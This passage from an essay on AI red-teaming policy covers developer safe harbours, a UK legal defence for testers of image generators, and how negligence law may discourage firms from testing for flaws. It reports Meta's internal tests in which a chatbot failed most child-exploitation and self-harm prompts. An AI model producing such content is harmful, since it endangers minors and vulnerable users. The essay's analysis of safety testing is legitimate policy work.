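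OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, though the wording left its scope somewhat unclear. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Three months later, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reported that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government made them. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), which draws on the same review of seven developers, still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

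HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbor for AI research in January. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith research as authorised, not to sue over it, to waive restrictive terms to a limited extent, and to support researchers if someone else sues them. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* also advises companies not to decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, which addresses the complaint about Meta and Anthropic.

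HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Adopting it doesn't expand the list of products that outsiders may test, and it covers only systems the company owns or controls. A hospital could therefore invite the nurse to attack its chatbot but could not waive the terms of the developer whose model runs it. It is also unclear how many companies have adopted the AI version. HackerOne named Anthropic among its customers at the launch, but neither its announcement nor its current guidance names any company that has adopted it, so researchers have to look for a badge on each company's page.

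The biggest developers have preferred their own arrangements for outside testing. In January 2026, CyberScoop described how OpenAI selected outsiders for a red-teaming network and commissioned work from them, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's policy on reporting vulnerabilities asked researchers to do only what was "minimally required" to prove that a flaw existed, and not to tell anyone else about it without notice from the company. The company said it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing. These rules are sensible for a security flaw that lets strangers into a database, but they suit the nurse less well. One bad answer proves that the flaw exists, but she would need hundreds of attempts to learn how often patients might see it.

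### When the test itself is a crime

A company's promise not to sue does not protect testers from criminal prosecution. This is a particular problem for anyone testing whether an image generator will make pictures of child sexual abuse. Making or possessing such a picture is a crime in Britain even if AI generated it, so a tester cannot prove that the safeguards fail without committing the offence.

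The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that companies were "legally blocked" from running these tests or took a significant legal risk if they did, and so couldn't verify that their safeguards worked. The Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

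The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create a legal defence for testers they have authorised. The defence can cover extreme pornography and fake intimate images as well as child abuse. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. Ministers can charge fees to cover their costs, set conditions, and make breaking those conditions an offence punishable by a fine.

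This power has existed since 29 June 2026, but it doesn't protect anyone until ministers write regulations and both houses of Parliament approve them. Ministers do not appear to have made any by early December, so testers still face the same legal risk as before. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners said more needed to be done when the government announced the plan. The power will allow developers to test but won't require them to.

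The defence will not protect an independent researcher who lacks ministers' approval. That seems an acceptable drawback here, because a general exception for research would give offenders an excuse. Requiring approval would be a bad model for tests of medical advice or racial bias, where the tester's work does much less harm and ministers might prefer not to approve their critics.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

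If the nurse reports her findings, she gives the developer a legal problem. A patient who sues for negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and that is much easier to show if the company knew about the danger. American courts can make a company hand over relevant internal documents before trial. A red-team report gives the patient's lawyer a date, a description of the flaw, perhaps an estimate of how often it occurs, and sometimes a recommended fix that managers turned down.

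In 1978, for example, jurors heard that Ford's own crash tests had shown the danger of the Pinto's fuel tank, which had ruptured in a crash and severely burned a 13-year-old passenger. They awarded him $125 million in punitive damages, which punish a company on top of compensating the victim. The judge cut the sum to $3.5 million.

A firm can also be negligent about a danger it should have known about. Under a test Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a firm is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. The patient must prove that a reasonable firm would have looked for the flaw, which is difficult.

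### Two firms with the same flaw

Two hypothetical firms each sell a chatbot with the flaw the nurse suspected. Each chatbot has a 20% chance of causing $50 million of harm to patients, an expected harm of $10 million. The first firm paid $1 million for a test that found the flaw, but released the chatbot anyway because a fix would have cost another $5 million. The second firm never looked for the flaw.

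Both firms should have fixed the flaw under Hand's test, because $6 million of testing and repairs would have prevented $10 million of expected harm. But suppose the patients would have a 90% chance of winning against the first firm, because its own report describes the flaw. They would have only a 40% chance against the second, which can argue that nobody would have thought to look for it. The second firm then expects to pay 0.2 × 0.4 × $50 million, or $4 million, while the first expects to pay $9 million on top of the $1 million it spent on the test.

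Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its defective product causes, however careful the firm was, so patients don't have to prove what it knew. The table assumes they would always win such a case. It also includes a version of negligence in which courts expect firms to test. In that version, patients' chance of winning against a firm that never looked for flaws rises to 90%.

| Firm's expected cost, $ million | Negligence | Negligence, if courts expect testing | Strict liability |
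|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Tests and releases anyway | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Tests and fixes the flaw | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Under ordinary negligence, the firm does best by not testing, which leaves patients exposed to the full $10 million of expected harm. Under the other two rules, it does best by testing and fixing the flaw. Testing and then ignoring the result is the most expensive choice under all three rules, even without punitive damages.

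If the fix cost $2 million instead of $5 million, testing and fixing would cost $3 million in total, and the firm would choose to do both even under ordinary negligence. Firms therefore have the most reason to avoid testing when they fear that a flaw would be expensive to fix. Frontier developers often have this fear, because fixing a flaw may mean retraining the model or missing a launch.

A firm deciding whether to test also doesn't know whether the flaw exists. Under strict liability, with the $5 million fix, the test is worth its price if the firm thinks it has more than a 20% chance of finding the flaw. If courts expect testing, that chance must be more than 25%. Under ordinary negligence, the test isn't worth its price even if the firm is certain the flaw is there.

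American courts have sometimes refused to excuse a firm just because its whole industry was careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case in 1932, Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though most tugs had none. As outside testing becomes more common, a developer will find it harder to defend a decision not to look for flaws. A patient's lawyer could cite the Accord as evidence of what the industry's own leaders think a careful company should do, even against a company that never signed it.

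It is less clear when strict liability would apply, because American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot counts as a product. In May 2025, though, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims to proceed against Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old user. Even for ordinary products, many courts ask whether a safer design would have been reasonable, which brings back part of the negligence test. The European Union has gone further with a revised directive that treats software as a product and is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A company may be able to escape liability under the directive by showing that no one could have discovered the flaw with the scientific knowledge of the time, but failing to look for the flaw is not a defense.

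### Test results in court

Meta's red-team results became evidence in a trial that opened in New Mexico in February 2026. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued the company over child safety on Facebook and Instagram. Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, testified about Meta's internal tests of a chatbot. According to *Meta Shares Truth About Troubled AI Chatbot*, a June 2025 report showed that the chatbot failed in 66.8% of tests on child sexual exploitation and 54.8% of tests on suicide and self-harm.

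Meta replied that it had halted the product's release after seeing those results. If so, it did what supporters of testing would want, but the failure rates still became national news. A cautious lawyer at another company could easily conclude that not measuring failure rates is safer.

Other documents in the case looked worse for Meta because they concerned products that people could use. LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* reports on a January filing of internal emails and messages. The filing alleged that Zuckerberg had let minors use AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions.

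Meta's lawyer told the jury that the company had warned the public that harmful content gets past its safeguards and "did not deceive anyone", according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). The jury found against Meta, but the verdict doesn't show that Meta lost because of the chatbot tests. The trial covered a large amount of internal correspondence and reports on child safety, according to PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*.

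Testing less to avoid creating evidence may not protect a developer, because lawyers can also use a lack of testing against it. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged, among other things, that the company had compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into a single week.

### Secrecy, legal credit and duties to test

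A company's simplest protection is to have its lawyers commission the red team, so that it can claim the report is confidential legal advice, but this doesn't always work. In 2020 a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, even though its law firm had commissioned the report, because the bank would have needed a similar one anyway. A developer that red-teams every model would have the same difficulty.

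Secrecy can also make the testing worse. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers often discouraged data breach investigators from writing full reports or recommending fixes. If lawyers keep a warning out of writing, engineers can't do much with it. Keeping the report secret also removes much of the testing's benefit to the public.

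Legislators could instead give legal protection to firms that pass an outside check, as California's SB 813 would have done. Ohio has similarly given businesses a defence against some data breach lawsuits since 2018 if they follow a recognised security standard. Such protection is better than secrecy because a company has to accept outside scrutiny to earn it. But it offers little to firms that expect to fail, which have the most reason not to look for flaws.

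If a statute required the test, that firm could no longer claim that nobody would have expected it to look. Many American courts also treat breaking a safety law as evidence of negligence, or even proof of it. In the example, a statute that specified a serious test would move the firm from the first column of the table to the second.

The main objection to protecting companies is that injured people may get nothing. If the first hypothetical firm could keep its report secret, and the patients' chance of winning fell from 90% to 40%, their expected compensation after an accident would fall from $45 million to $20 million. Official approval can bar a lawsuit altogether. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a heart catheter that had burst inside a patient, because federal regulators had approved the device before it went on sale.

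Legislators can avoid this by limiting the protection. They could reduce fines and punitive damages for a company that finds a flaw, reports it to a regulator and fixes it by a deadline, while leaving patients free to sue for their actual losses. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency can waive much of the fine for a company that discovers its own violation, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60. The agency excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm.

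Under those terms, the first hypothetical firm would get no protection, because it knew about the flaw and released the chatbot anyway. A firm that had tested for the flaw and fixed it would face much less legal risk from its own report. A patient injured by something the testers missed could still sue.
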